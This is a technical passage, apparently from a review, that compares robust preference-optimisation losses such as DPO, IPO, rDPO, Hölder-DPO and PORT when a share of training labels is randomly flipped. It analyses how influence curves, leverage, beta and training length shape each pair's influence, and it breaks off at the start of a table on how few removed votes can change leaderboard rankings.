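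A developer could also limit each annotator's total influence. The losses discussed here at most limit the influence of a single label, so an annotator with 1,000 labels can have up to 1,000 times that influence. To limit the total, the developer could add up the gradients from each annotator's labels and scale the sum down whenever its length exceeds a fixed limit. Privacy researchers already do this to limit how much a model can reveal about one person.

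With the logistic loss, such a limit would mainly affect annotators who consistently differ from the model. If an annotator's preferences match the fitted probabilities, the effects of expected and surprising labels on the fit roughly cancel. Consistent differences add up, whether they come from carelessness, bias or a minority view. The more such annotators disagree with the model, the more RE-PO reduces their influence, much as a redescending curve does for single labels. A fixed limit would instead work like Huber's loss, leaving annotators some influence however much they disagree.

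Both approaches need data that records who gave each label. Chen and colleagues note that the vast majority of preference datasets either have one annotator per comparison or include only the combined result.

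## What happens to trained models when preference labels are flipped

Researchers can't tell exactly which labels in a real preference dataset are wrong, so they flip a known share of the training labels at random, train the same model with several losses, and compare the results. Redescending losses usually beat DPO in these tests, but so do some losses that still give badly misfitted pairs a lot of influence. If the influence of those pairs decided the results, redescending losses would do best, DPO would do worse, and IPO, whose influence curve is unbounded, would do worst.

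### Memorised flips in a digit task

In the simplest test, the digit task mentioned earlier, Nishimori and colleagues trained small networks to pick the larger of two digits. Their simulated annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model with the digit as the reward, so about 9% of the labels favour the smaller digit before any are flipped. The table shows percentage accuracy on test pairs, averaged over five runs. The last column is a prediction explained below.

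| Flip rate | Logistic | Hinge | Unhinged | Sigmoid | Ramp | Copying rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8 | 89.4 | 77.7 | 91.2 | 92.2 | 89.8 |
| 10% | 80.8 | 81.2 | 76.9 | 88.9 | 89.9 | 81.8 |
| 20% | 73.9 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 85.6 | 86.8 | 73.9 |
| 30% | 66.2 | 66.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 | 82.2 | 65.9 |
| 40% | 58.3 | 57.6 | 61.6 | 68.8 | 70.8 | 58.0 |

With the logistic and hinge losses, accuracy falls almost linearly as more labels are flipped. These results match a simple rule in which the network has memorised its training labels and judges each new pair by copying the label of a similar training pair. If its accuracy without flips is $a$, a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ lowers it to $(1-\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon(1-a)$. For the logistic loss, this formula is always within about one percentage point of the measured accuracy. After 100 passes through the data, the network had apparently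 learned the flipped labels as thoroughly as the correct ones.

Flipping 40% of the preference labels reduced accuracy by about 32 points with the logistic and hinge losses. The drop was much smaller with the ramp and sigmoid losses, at 21 or 22 points, as their redescending curves would suggest. But it was smallest with the unhinged loss, at 16 points, even though its curve is flat, so a curve doesn't have to redescend to resist flips.

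### How many clean pairs one flip cancels

The sigmoid, ramp and unhinged losses are all symmetric, so $w(m) = w(-m)$. If the model ranks clean and flipped pairs correctly with a margin of $m$, and all have equal leverage, one flipped pair cancels the pull of

$$\frac{w(-m)}{w(m)}$$

clean pairs. For a symmetric loss, this ratio is 1 wherever the weights are not zero. For the logistic loss, as shown earlier, it grows as $e^m$.

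| Loss | Clean pairs cancelled by one flip, at a margin of 2 |
|---|---|
| DPO | 7.4 |
| Savage (Hölder-DPO, $\gamma = 1$) | 7.4 |
| rDPO and UDPO, assumed flip rate 20% | 2.7 |
| ROPO, $\alpha = 14$ | 1.5 |
| rDPO and UDPO, assumed flip rate 40% | 1.4 |
| Sigmoid, unhinged, Hölder-DPO ($\gamma = 2$), Dr. DPO ($\beta' = 1$) | 1 |

rDPO and UDPO share a row because their ratios are identical at every margin. With $a = c/(1-c)$, both equal

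$$\frac{w(-m)}{w(m)} = \frac{e^m + a}{1 + a\,e^m},$$

even though rDPO's weight on misfitted pairs is higher than DPO's and UDPO's falls to zero. The ratios have to agree, because the two losses give the same estimate for repeated votes on a single pair. Random flips mostly test this ratio. The far tail of the curve matters more when a few flipped pairs have much higher leverage than the rest, as in the earlier one-feature examples.

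The ratio may also explain a result from the film-review test by Fujisawa and colleagues, who varied $\gamma$ in Hölder-DPO with 40% of the labels flipped. Hölder-DPO flags the pairs with the lowest fitted probabilities as flipped. The last column below follows from the estimated flip rate and precision they report.

| $\gamma$ | Average reward | Flagged pairs that were flips | Flips that the method flagged |
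|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 93% | 55% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 79% | 86% |

The largest improvement in reward comes between $\gamma = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$. Both curves redescend, but only the curve for $\gamma = 2$ is symmetric. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry, because a pair at a margin of −2 also has a much lower relative weight with $\gamma = 2$ (0.18 against 0.74). When used to find flipped labels, the default of $\gamma = 2$ misses almost half of them but flags few pairs wrongly.

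### Language models trained with the same settings for every loss

In the film-review test, Fujisawa and colleagues found that Hölder-DPO had the highest average reward over ten runs at every flip rate from 10% to 40%. DPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO stopped improving early in training, while Hölder-DPO kept improving. But the test suits a redescending loss very well. The same sentiment classifier labelled the training pairs and scored the trained models, and the researchers had removed pairs with similar scores, so a label that the model gave a very low probability was almost certainly flipped.

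They also used Golden HH, a version of Anthropic's dialogue data in which GPT-4 wrote the winning responses. Hölder-DPO again did best at every flip rate with both base models, and the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 trained with it was the only model to beat the GPT-4 responses more than half the time. On OASST1, a dataset of multilingual conversations, they flipped 40% of the labels and got these win rates in percent:

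| Method | Ministral 8B | NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0 | 60.2 |
| rDPO | 57.4 | 59.9 |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6 | 62.0 |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1 | 64.7 |

Here the ranking of the methods matches their loss curves. But the experiments probably understate Dr. DPO's robustness, because they used groups of four pairs, and small groups weaken its protection against flipped labels.

Nishimori and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and, separately, on 20,000 from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled. They used $\beta = 0.1$, the same learning rate and one pass through the data for every loss. They tested ROPO's loss without its filtering steps, and gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. They used GPT-4o mini as the judge.

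| Method | HH-RLHF, no flips | HH-RLHF, 40% | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| cDPO | 84.3 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 54.4 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| ROPO loss | 86.3 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid loss leads DPO by 2.5 and 5.2 points at a flip rate of 40%, but it already leads by 1.3 and 3.0 points without added flips. Only about half of its advantage appears after flips are added. Some of the initial lead may also come from robustness to the errors already in the original labels. The ramp loss, which did best on the digits, ends level with DPO on HH-RLHF.

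These averages cover ten sets of generated responses, not ten training runs, so the reported standard deviations of 1 to 2 points don't include variation from training. The first column gives a rough check on that variation, because cDPO and rDPO are exactly the same loss as DPO when no labels are flipped. The three scores there differ by at most 0.2 points, which is reassuring unless the runs shared a random seed. In that case, the close scores would be little evidence that training variation is small.

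Liang and colleagues also measured the effect of the ROPO loss on its own. On UltraFeedback with a Mistral 7B model, it scored 1.4 points below DPO without added flips and 3.7 points above it with 40% of the labels flipped. At 40% flips, filtering out the pairs with the highest losses raised the score by another 1.7 points, and generating replacement pairs lowered it by 0.4. In these results, the change of loss contributed more than the filtering at both 20% and 40% flips, although Liang and colleagues call the filtering the most effective part of ROPO.

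### Where the order of the curves fails

Wang and colleagues report much larger differences. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries. GPT-5 compared each trained model's responses with those the same model gave before preference training. The table shows the trained models' win rates, averaged over the two models and two datasets. The weights assume a flip rate of 20% for cDPO, rDPO and UDPO, and $\beta' = 1$ for Dr. DPO.

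| Method | Weight at −6 relative to weight at 0 | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 7.0 | 81.5 | 69.9 |
| cDPO | 2.7 | 73.7 | 59.8 |
| DPO | 2.0 | 76.7 | 59.7 |
| rDPO | 1.6 | 84.3 | 75.0 |
| UDPO | 0.02 | 86.3 | 76.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.01 | 84.5 | 75.8 |

DPO lost 17 points on average when preference labels were flipped. UDPO, Dr. DPO and rDPO each lost 9 or 10, although rDPO's influence curve does not redescend. These losses match the ratio in the previous table better than they match the tails of the influence curves. IPO's result matches neither, because IPO gives misfitted pairs the most influence but lost only 12 points. With the Llama model on HH-RLHF and 40% of labels flipped, IPO won 80.0% of comparisons and DPO won 69.8%.

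The ranking among the redescending losses isn't stable across models either. On TL;DR with 40% of the labels flipped, Dr. DPO beat UDPO by 82.9% to 77.2% with the Llama model, but UDPO was slightly ahead with the Qwen model, by 71.3% to 70.5%.

Wang and colleagues used larger models for UltraFeedback and added no flips. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, IPO (72.7%) and rDPO (72.1%) came close to UDPO (74.3%), while Dr. DPO (65.8%) scored about the same as DPO (65.4%). Dr. DPO had nearly matched UDPO on the smaller datasets, so its advantage seems to depend a lot on the setting.

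In another test, flips were more likely when a reward model gave the two responses similar scores. Redescending curves should help less here, because flips on close pairs have small margins. With the Qwen model on HH-RLHF and an average flip rate of 20%, UDPO's lead over DPO shrank from 13.0 points under uniform flips to 9.2. At 40%, it shrank from 14.8 to 11.6. The 20% test is more informative, because when the average is already 40%, the rates cannot vary much between pairs without many of them passing 50%.

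### Why rDPO helps in some studies only

The sharpest conflict between the papers concerns rDPO. The table shows how far it was ahead of DPO at a flip rate of 40%.

| Study | Number of tests | rDPO's lead over DPO, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Fujisawa and colleagues, OASST1 | 2 | −0.6 to −0.3 |
| Nishimori and colleagues | 2 | −0.3 to 0.1 |
| Liang and colleagues | 6 | 0.5 to 10.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 | 9.9 to 21.2 |

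Training length probably explains part of this. The losses give comparisons similar weights while margins are small, but the weights differ more as margins grow. Nishimori and colleagues trained for one pass and Wang and colleagues for three, with the same learning rate, the same $\beta$ on HH-RLHF and closely related Llama models. With 40% of labels flipped, DPO's win rate fell by 5 points in the first study and by 16 in the second. The data, judges and comparison responses also differed, so this is not a controlled comparison.

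Liang and colleagues test this more directly. On TL;DR with 20% flips, the win rate of their Mistral model trained with DPO fell from 56.8% after one pass to 48.6% after three. Without added flips, the win rate of their Llama 2 model rose from 49.0% after one pass to 53.6% after two. More training helps when the labels are good, but it also gives DPO more time to memorise flips. Studies that train for longer will therefore tend to find larger benefits from robust losses.

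Training length can't explain the results on OASST1, where Fujisawa and colleagues also trained for three passes. They say they kept the defaults of TRL, a widely used software library, for everything except $\beta$ and $\gamma$. TRL's default flip rate is zero, which makes rDPO identical to DPO. If they used that default for rDPO, it would explain why the scores are so close.

The tests by Nishimori and colleagues raise a similar doubt. In their appendix, the rDPO loss has a wrong sign, which would turn it into cDPO multiplied by a constant. But the appendix also swaps the two weights in cDPO, and a model trained with that formula would learn to prefer the losing responses. Since cDPO scored normally, the code can't have matched the printed cDPO formula, and the wrong sign in rDPO may also be a misprint.

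Choosing the assumed flip rate also matters. Wang and colleagues tried three assumed rates for rDPO at each level of added flips, and three settings each for cDPO, Dr. DPO and UDPO. They list no search for DPO or IPO. With 1,000 test prompts, a win rate near 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points from sampling error. If they selected settings on the test prompts, picking the best of three equally good ones would add about one point to the win rate. This is small compared with leads of 10 or 20 points, though the real benefit of finding a better setting could be larger.

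The correction makes results worse on clean data. In all six tests by Liang and colleagues, rDPO did worse than DPO without added flips and better than DPO with 40% flipped. The unhinged loss showed the same pattern against the logistic loss on the digits. The similarity is probably not a coincidence, because rDPO gives pairs nearly equal weight when the assumed flip rate is high. At 40%, a pair at a margin of −6 has only 1.2 times the weight of a pair at zero.

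### Base models, judges and chance

Changing only the base model can reverse which method does better, so a study with one base model could favor either. On TL;DR with 40% of labels flipped, Liang and colleagues found that DPO beat IPO by 49.6% to 45.2% with Mistral, but IPO beat DPO by 51.6% to 35.2% with Llama 2. Across their six combinations of model and dataset, each method won three times.

The results also depend on which judge scores the model. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, compared DPO and Dr. DPO with their own method, DPO-PRO, which discourages confident rankings when the preference signal is weak. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Phi-3 model on UltraFeedback and scored it with a reward model and GPT-4o mini. The table shows win rates, with DPO-PRO at its mildest setting.

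| Method | Reward model, no flips | Reward model, 30% | GPT-4o mini, no flips | GPT-4o mini, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 43.8 | 36.2 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 44.9 | 38.8 |
| DPO-PRO | 32.6 | 27.8 | 43.2 | 35.2 |

With no labels flipped, the two judges rank the three methods in opposite orders. With 30% of labels flipped, both rank Dr. DPO first, which contradicts the paper's statement that DPO-PRO beats both baselines at every noise level on the reward-model measures.

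This comparison of DPO with Dr. DPO is especially useful because the researchers had no stake in either method. They trained with two pairs per batch, which makes it harder for Dr. DPO to reduce the influence of flipped pairs. If clean pairs have a margin of 2 and flipped ones −2, Dr. DPO with $\beta' = 1$ multiplies a flipped pair's DPO weight by 0.47 on average in batches of two, compared with 0.18 in a large batch. Dr. DPO still did better than DPO, but by less than three points.

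Kim and colleagues also switched 60% of the labels, and DPO-PRO did best. But at that rate the labels favour the wrong response more often than the right one, so the method that learns least from them does best. Dr. DPO had the lowest win rate with both judges, which makes sense because it suppresses minority labels, and those were now the correct ones.

In a second task, writing reward functions for a public health programme, Dr. DPO's win rate rose from 40.0% to 54.8% when 30% of the labels were flipped, and DPO-PRO's rose from 35.3% to 63.9%. Worse labels are unlikely to have improved both methods this much, so something else probably varied between the runs.

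Wang and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5, against three human annotators on 100 prompts, using models trained with 40% of preference labels flipped. UDPO beat DPO by 9 points with GPT-5 as the judge and by 5 points with the human annotators. The rescaled version of UDPO ranked second with GPT-5 and first with the annotators.

Those two versions of UDPO also help show which score differences are too small to matter. Their losses differ only by a constant factor, which would change the step size under plain gradient descent. But the experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so most of the factor cancels and the peak heights of the curves exaggerate the difference in step size. The two versions' scores on HH-RLHF and TL;DR still differ by up to 2.1 points, so leads of a point or two in these tables mean very little, unless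 gradient clipping contributed to that gap.

### A fixed β and the success of IPO

Wang and colleagues, Nishimori and colleagues, and Fujisawa and colleagues all use the same $\beta$ for every loss on a given dataset. This may be unfair to some losses, because in the summarisation experiments by Tang and colleagues described earlier, the losses reached similar peak win rates at very different values of $\beta$, around 1 for the squared losses and mostly around 10 for the others.

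On TL;DR, Wang and colleagues used $\beta = 0.5$. If the values from Tang and colleagues carry over, this is close to the best setting for IPO but about a twentieth of the best setting for DPO. With the Llama model and no flipped labels, IPO's win rate was 86.5% and DPO's was 72.2%. The gap was about the same with 40% of labels flipped (69.3% against 56.1%), so flips don't explain IPO's lead here.

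On HH-RLHF with the same model, IPO resisted flips better. The two methods were level without added flips, but IPO was 10 points ahead when 40% of the labels were flipped. A plausible reason is that IPO's finite target keeps a flexible model from raising the margins of memorised flips without limit. IPO also improved from 85.6% to 89.3% when 20% of the labels were flipped. Some of that gain may be chance, but random flips also shrink the fitted margins under the squared loss, which could help if $\beta$ was too small.

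A larger $\beta$ would also limit how far DPO drifts towards the flipped labels, so tuning it at each flip rate might close much of the gap. Tang and colleagues never varied the flip rate, so their results don't settle this. But $\beta$ can't explain everything, because rDPO pushes margins up harder than DPO does and still beat it by 13.7 points on TL;DR without added flips.

### Reward models as a test without β

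Wang and colleagues also trained reward models with the same data, base models and flips. A reward model has no $\beta$ and no reference model, so this comparison avoids the problem. They had each reward model choose the best of 20 responses, and GPT-5 compared its choice with a default response from the same language model. These are the average win rates over both models and datasets:

| Loss for the reward model | No added flips | 40% flips |
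|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 76.0 | 61.5 |
| rDPO's correction | 74.9 | 64.5 |
| UDPO's likelihood (URM) | 78.3 | 70.0 |

With 40% of labels flipped, URM is 8.5 points ahead of the logistic loss, about half of UDPO's lead over DPO. The rest of UDPO's lead probably comes more from $\beta$ and the reference model than from how it treats flips. rDPO's correction gains only 3 points, whereas its average lead over DPO was 15. The two corrected losses have the same ratio of flipped to clean weights at a given assumed flip rate, so the gap between them is some evidence that a redescending tail helps, but the gap could also come from rDPO's push towards ever larger margins.

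URM helped most where using the logistic reward model was worse than using none. With the Qwen model on HH-RLHF and 40% of the preference labels flipped, the response that the logistic reward model picked out of 20 beat the default response only 43.9% of the time, compared with 58.2% for URM's pick. When Wang and colleagues then trained the language model by reinforcement learning against these rewards, it beat its starting point 48.5% of the time with the logistic reward model and 56.5% with URM.

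## What else sets a comparison's influence during training

On the first step of DPO training, the choice of loss makes almost no difference. The model starts out equal to its reference, so every margin is zero and any one loss gives every pair the same weight, $w(0)$. The first gradient is

$$-\frac{w(0)}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla m_i,$$

which points the same way for the logistic, hinge, squared and redescending losses. Only its length depends on the loss, and an optimiser such as AdamW mostly cancels the length. (DiscoPOP, whose weight at zero is negative, is an exception. The argument also doesn't cover reward models or SimPO, whose margins are not zero at the start.)

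A flipped pair therefore starts with the same weight as a clean one. If 20% of labels are flipped and all pairs have equal leverage, the flips cancel a quarter of the clean pairs' pull, and the model still moves in the right direction. Flipped pairs get negative margins only because training on similar clean pairs lowers their margins. Until that happens, a redescending curve can't weight them less than clean pairs.

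### How β, the learning rate and the number of passes move the margins

Suppose that all pairs are alike and correctly labelled, and that a developer trains on them with the logistic loss by plain gradient descent. Each step raises the margin by the learning rate times $\sigma(-m)$ times the squared length of $\nabla m$. Let $s$ be the running total of the learning rate times that squared length. Then

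$$\frac{dm}{ds} = \frac{1}{1+e^m}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m + e^m - 1 = s.$$

Reaching a margin of 1 takes $s = 2.7$, a margin of 2 takes 8.4 and a margin of 6 takes 408. The value of $s$ is proportional to the learning rate, to the number of steps and, because $\nabla m$ is proportional to $\beta$, to $\beta^2$.

The table starts from the assumption that one pass through the data brings clean pairs to a margin of 1. It then changes one setting at a time. The last two columns give the weight of a flipped pair at the opposite margin, relative to its weight at the start.

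| Change | Margin of clean pairs | Flipped pair, DPO | Flipped pair, Hölder-DPO ($\gamma = 2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the $\beta$ | 0.31 | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| None | 1.00 | 1.46 | 0.62 |
| Two passes, or twice the learning rate | 1.58 | 1.66 | 0.32 |
| Three passes | 1.97 | 1.76 | 0.18 |
| Twice the $\beta$ | 2.26 | 1.81 | 0.12 |

Under Hölder-DPO, flipped pairs keep 95% of their initial weight with half the $\beta$, so the redescending curve barely reduces their influence. With twice the $\beta$, they keep 12%. With AdamW, early margins should grow roughly in proportion to $\beta$ instead of $\beta^2$, but they still stay small when $\beta$ is small.

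A test with a small $\beta$ and one pass over the data may compare losses mostly at margins where their curves agree. A redescending loss works best if learning from the correctly labelled pairs pushes the margins of flipped pairs well below zero before the model memorises their labels.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse the early phase of training, before the loss has moved far from its initial value. Their guarantee covers DPO, IPO and SLiC together. It holds for a number of steps proportional to

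$$\frac{1}{\text{learning rate}\times\beta^2\times D},$$

where $D$ is the largest curvature of the loss at non-negative margins. $D$ is 1/4 for the logistic loss and 2 for the squared loss, so the guarantee lasts eight times as long for DPO as for IPO at the same settings. Within that period, if the two kinds of preference are well separated and the dataset is large, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly stays near zero until the flip rate gets close to one half. This is the majority effect of the first step, extended over many steps.

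The theorem assumes one-token responses and prompts whose internal representations form two clusters of equal-length vectors, so comparisons can differ little in leverage. Im and Li checked the assumption about representations with Llama-3.1-8B on short statements about an AI's personality and goals. The lengths varied by less than 1%, and the average cosine similarity between a representation and its cluster's mean was 0.96. Ordinary preference data, with responses of several hundred tokens, are much less uniform.

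### Leverage in language models

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the gradient of the margin is also a sum over tokens. A pair of 400-token responses has about twice the leverage of a pair of 100-token responses if the gradients of different tokens point in unrelated directions, and four times the leverage if they all point the same way.

The content of the responses matters as well as their length. If two responses begin with the same words, those words contribute nothing, because their gradients are identical and cancel. A token that the model already predicts with 99% probability also contributes little. Its gradient at the network's output layer is at most about 1/70 as large as that of a token with a probability of 1%. Two comparisons with the same margin can therefore affect the model by very different amounts, especially if one of them contains rare words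 or odd formatting.

In the earlier one-feature example, a single flipped pair with 200 times the usual leverage outweighed the other pairs in the first step. A smaller difference in leverage is enough if flips are common. If 20 of 100 pairs are flipped and have four times the leverage of the other 80, along the same direction, the two groups' gradients cancel and the margins stay at zero under every loss discussed here. With slightly more leverage, the flipped pairs outweigh the clean ones, and a redescending loss would then reduce the clean pairs' influence.

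### PORT reweights tokens

Zhu and colleagues make leverage part of their method in PORT. They start with the gradient bias, which is the difference between the average gradient on the flipped data and the average gradient on clean data. If a pair with clean margin $m$ flips with probability $\eta$, the bias is

$$B = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\eta\,\big(w(m) + w(-m)\big)\,\nabla m\,\big].$$

For the logistic loss, $w(m) + w(-m)$ is 1 at every margin, and for the squared loss it is 4. The weighting therefore doesn't depend on the margin, and the length of the bias is at most a constant times $\mathbb{E}[\eta\,\lVert\nabla m\rVert]$, the expected product of the flip probability and the gradient norm. So under DPO, a likely flip biases the gradient most when the pair has high leverage, regardless of how well the model fits it.

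PORT applies this bound to tokens. It splits the margin into one term $\delta_t$ for each position in the two responses and multiplies each term by its own weight. Zhu and colleagues minimise an upper bound on the bias plus a penalty for moving away from equal weights, and get weights proportional to

$$\exp\big(-\lambda\,\eta\,\lVert\nabla\delta_t\rVert\big).$$

Nobody knows $\eta$ for a real pair, and computing a gradient for every token is expensive. PORT therefore uses a stand-in. It ranks all the token probabilities in a batch from 0 to 1 and compares the rank of the losing response's token, $F_{l,t}$, with the rank of the winning response's token at the same position, $F_{w,t}$. The weight is

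$$1.5\,\exp\big(-0.3\,(F_{l,t} - F_{w,t})\big)$$

at the paper's settings. (One figure caption prints the exponent with the opposite sign, which would favour the suspect tokens.) These weights depend on the model's probabilities, not on changes from the reference, so PORT can treat tokens differently from the first step.

The stand-in is only a rough match for the quantity it replaces. Their correlation was 0.45 over 8,752 tokens, so the stand-in accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Tokens at the same position in two different responses may also be unrelated. And when the model assigns a much higher probability to the losing token than to the winning one, either the label or the model could be wrong, the same ambiguity that affects redescending losses.

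PORT's weights are also less selective than the phrase "suppressing corrupted tokens" suggests. Ranks lie between 0 and 1, so every weight lies between 1.11 and 2.02, and PORT gives even the most suspect token more weight than DPO does. Much of the change resembles raising $\beta$ by half. Comparing PORT with DPO at 1.5 times the $\beta$ would show how much the token ranking itself contributes.

The table shows win rates in percent on Anthropic's dialogue data at three flip rates. SamS chooses which pairs to train on in each batch, and β-DPO adjusts $\beta$ during training.

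| Method | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.3 | 56.8 | 53.4 |
| SamS | 65.9 | 65.8 | 60.1 |
| β-DPO | 66.7 | 64.3 | 60.9 |
| PORT | 68.5 | 67.6 | 65.9 |

PORT's lead over DPO grows from 9.2 to 12.5 points as flips increase. Most of the lead is already there at 20%, so some of it may have nothing to do with flips. When errors were concentrated among close calls instead, at an error level of 40%, PORT reached 62.5%, Dr. DPO 58.5% and DPO 53.5%. On AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following benchmark, with 30% of labels flipped, PORT beat SamS by 67.6% to 64.8% with Llama 2 7B but was level with it on Qwen3-4B, at 53.6% against 53.8%. (DPO and PORT have exactly the same two win rates, 56.8% and 67.6%, on AlpacaFarm with Llama 2 as on the dialogue data with 30% flips, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

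Zhu and colleagues prove that a little reweighting reduces the bias if a certain condition holds. For random flips, the condition requires the flip rate to exceed the average of $\sigma(-m)$ over clean pairs. That average is one half at the start of training, so the condition fails for any flip rate below 50%. They acknowledge this and explain that early reweighting removes more clean signal than noise. With 20% flips and equal margins, the condition holds once margins pass $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. This is also the value at which the margin stops growing under DPO with 20% random flips, if all pairs are alike.

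They say that the condition arises naturally early in training when errors are concentrated among close calls. This seems wrong, because their argument assumes that the model's margins already equal the true reward differences. At the start of training the margins are zero, and the average is again one half.

### Methods that use the rest of the batch

Under a fixed influence curve, a pair's influence depends on the size of its margin, and therefore on $\beta$ and the length of training. A method that compares pairs within a batch can avoid this dependence, because the pair with the highest loss stays the same even if all margins are ten times smaller. RAPPO's filter, described earlier, works this way.

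*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) controls influence through the batch in two ways. One is a soft form of winsorising, a classical treatment of outliers that pulls extreme values in to a less extreme limit instead of deleting them. An earlier version of the method was called wDPO, for winsorised DPO. CompassDPO applies soft winsorising to the pairs with the highest losses, so that they still contribute something but do not dominate the batch.

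The method also changes the direction of some updates by mixing losses. If the mixing resembles cDPO's, giving equal credit to both responses would reduce the weight of a pair at a margin of −2 from 0.88 to 0.38. The method does this only for a limited number of pairs, and only after a warm-up period. The delay makes sense because every pair starts with a loss of 0.69, so the pairs can't yet be ranked by loss.

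Liu and colleagues tested CompassDPO on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF with four base models, and report that it beat DPO and its main variants, most clearly when they deliberately flipped labels. But capping losses does not by itself deal with leverage, because the cap would not change a pair with an ordinary loss and a very large gradient.

In batch methods, a comparison's influence also depends on which other pairs are in its batch. PORT needs a batch to rank its tokens. With a half-billion-parameter model, its win rate was 44.3% with 16 pairs per batch, 42.8% with four and 39.1% with one.

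### Direct estimates of influence in DPO

Influence functions combine the curve and leverage in one number. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* scores each training pair by

$$\sigma(-m)\,\big\langle v,\ \nabla m\big\rangle,$$

where $v$ is the direction that would most quickly lower the loss on a validation set. The curve, $\sigma(-m)$, is always positive. Whether a pair helps or harms therefore depends entirely on the direction of its gradient.

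The researchers trained two models of about a billion parameters or less on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They then divided the pairs into thirds by score and continued training on each third separately. After training on the lowest third, the average margin on test pairs fell below zero, so these pairs taught the model to prefer the wrong responses. Training on the highest third kept raising the average test margin, but the test loss fell and then rose, because a few test pairs gained very large margins while the margins of many others fell. Only training on the middle third steadily improved both the average margin and the loss.

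This is partly a limitation of the score, which measures the effect of a very small step towards the validation set. Continued training on the highest-scoring pairs goes far beyond that. The validation labels also contain errors, so agreeing with them as closely as possible is not quite the goal.

Scoring 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on one GPU for the 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers therefore replaced the scores with two measures that need no gradients and took five minutes. One is the pair's margin after a short first round of training. The other is how much lower the pair's loss is under a second model trained on the validation set. They kept the pairs in the middle range on both measures.

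The margin correlates positively with the influence score, at about 0.67 on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The curve alone would not produce this, since $\sigma(-m)$ falls as the margin rises. Training has probably already raised the margins of pairs whose gradients agree with the rest of the data. If so, a low margin suggests a pair whose gradient points in an unusual direction. Keeping only the middle range gives zero weight to pairs at both ends, much like the ramp loss, but the limits are percentiles, so they adapt to $\beta$.

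These are win rates in percent against the supervised starting model on UltraFeedback.

| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 77.6 | 61.4 |
| Random 64% | 74.8 | 61.5 |
| 64% selected by a reward model | 82.7 | 64.2 |
| 64% in the middle range | 84.0 | 67.3 |
| Only the pairs that this selection drops | 64.3 | 54.8 |

With the Llama model, selecting 64% of the pairs by GPT-4's scores gave 80.6%. The random selection shows that using less data does not explain the gain. The selected pairs differed between models, but overlapped more within a model family than across families. This fits the influence formula, in which the margin and leverage both depend on the network.

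### How reliable the estimates are for large networks

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, keep the curvature term that the previous method leaves out. They trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries from TL;DR, adjusting only 0.12% of its parameters. Instead of inverting the Hessian $H$, they solve

$$(H + 0.01\,I)\,x = g$$

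for each validation gradient $g$ with the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of $H$ with a vector. The influence of a training pair is then minus the dot product of $x$ with its gradient.

Removing the 10% of pairs with the most harmful scores and retraining raised accuracy by 1.5 points, which is about one standard error with 1,000 test pairs and not statistically significant. Scores computed without the curvature were no better than random selection at finding harmful pairs. But mostly the same pairs scored worst with and without the curvature, so the difference in results may also be due to chance.

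The two methods hardly agreed on which pairs were most helpful, and the simpler method did better there. Removing the 30% of pairs it rated most helpful reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the 30% chosen by the version with curvature reduced it to about 56%. This may be because the algorithm estimates $H$ from a new batch of 20 pairs at every step, but the conjugate gradient method assumes a fixed matrix.

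Influence estimates have done better at finding a known kind of error. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* flipped 6.56% of the labels in a dialogue dataset to favour longer responses. Its influence scores ranked a biased pair as more harmful than an unbiased one 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for other scoring methods. When the flipped labels favoured flattery, they did so 71% of the time. On the original labels, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspect pairs to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs.

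These results depend on a suitable validation set. Fifty examples were enough if they resembled the training data, but with examples from a different dataset the 80% fell to 62%. The estimates also use an approximation whose worst-case error grows with the square of the number of parameters in each layer. Exact scores are infeasible to compute for an 8-billion-parameter model, so nobody can check the estimates against them. The evidence therefore supports using influence scores to choose pairs for review, but not to measure how much a single comparison changed the model.

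### How few votes can change a ranking

Small Bradley-Terry models can be tested much more strictly because they are quick to refit. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied leaderboards that rank language models by fitting one score per model to users' votes. They used influence functions to find the votes that most supported the leader, removed those votes and refitted the scores exactly. Every rank change they reported is therefore real, although the search can miss some.

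| Dataset | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|
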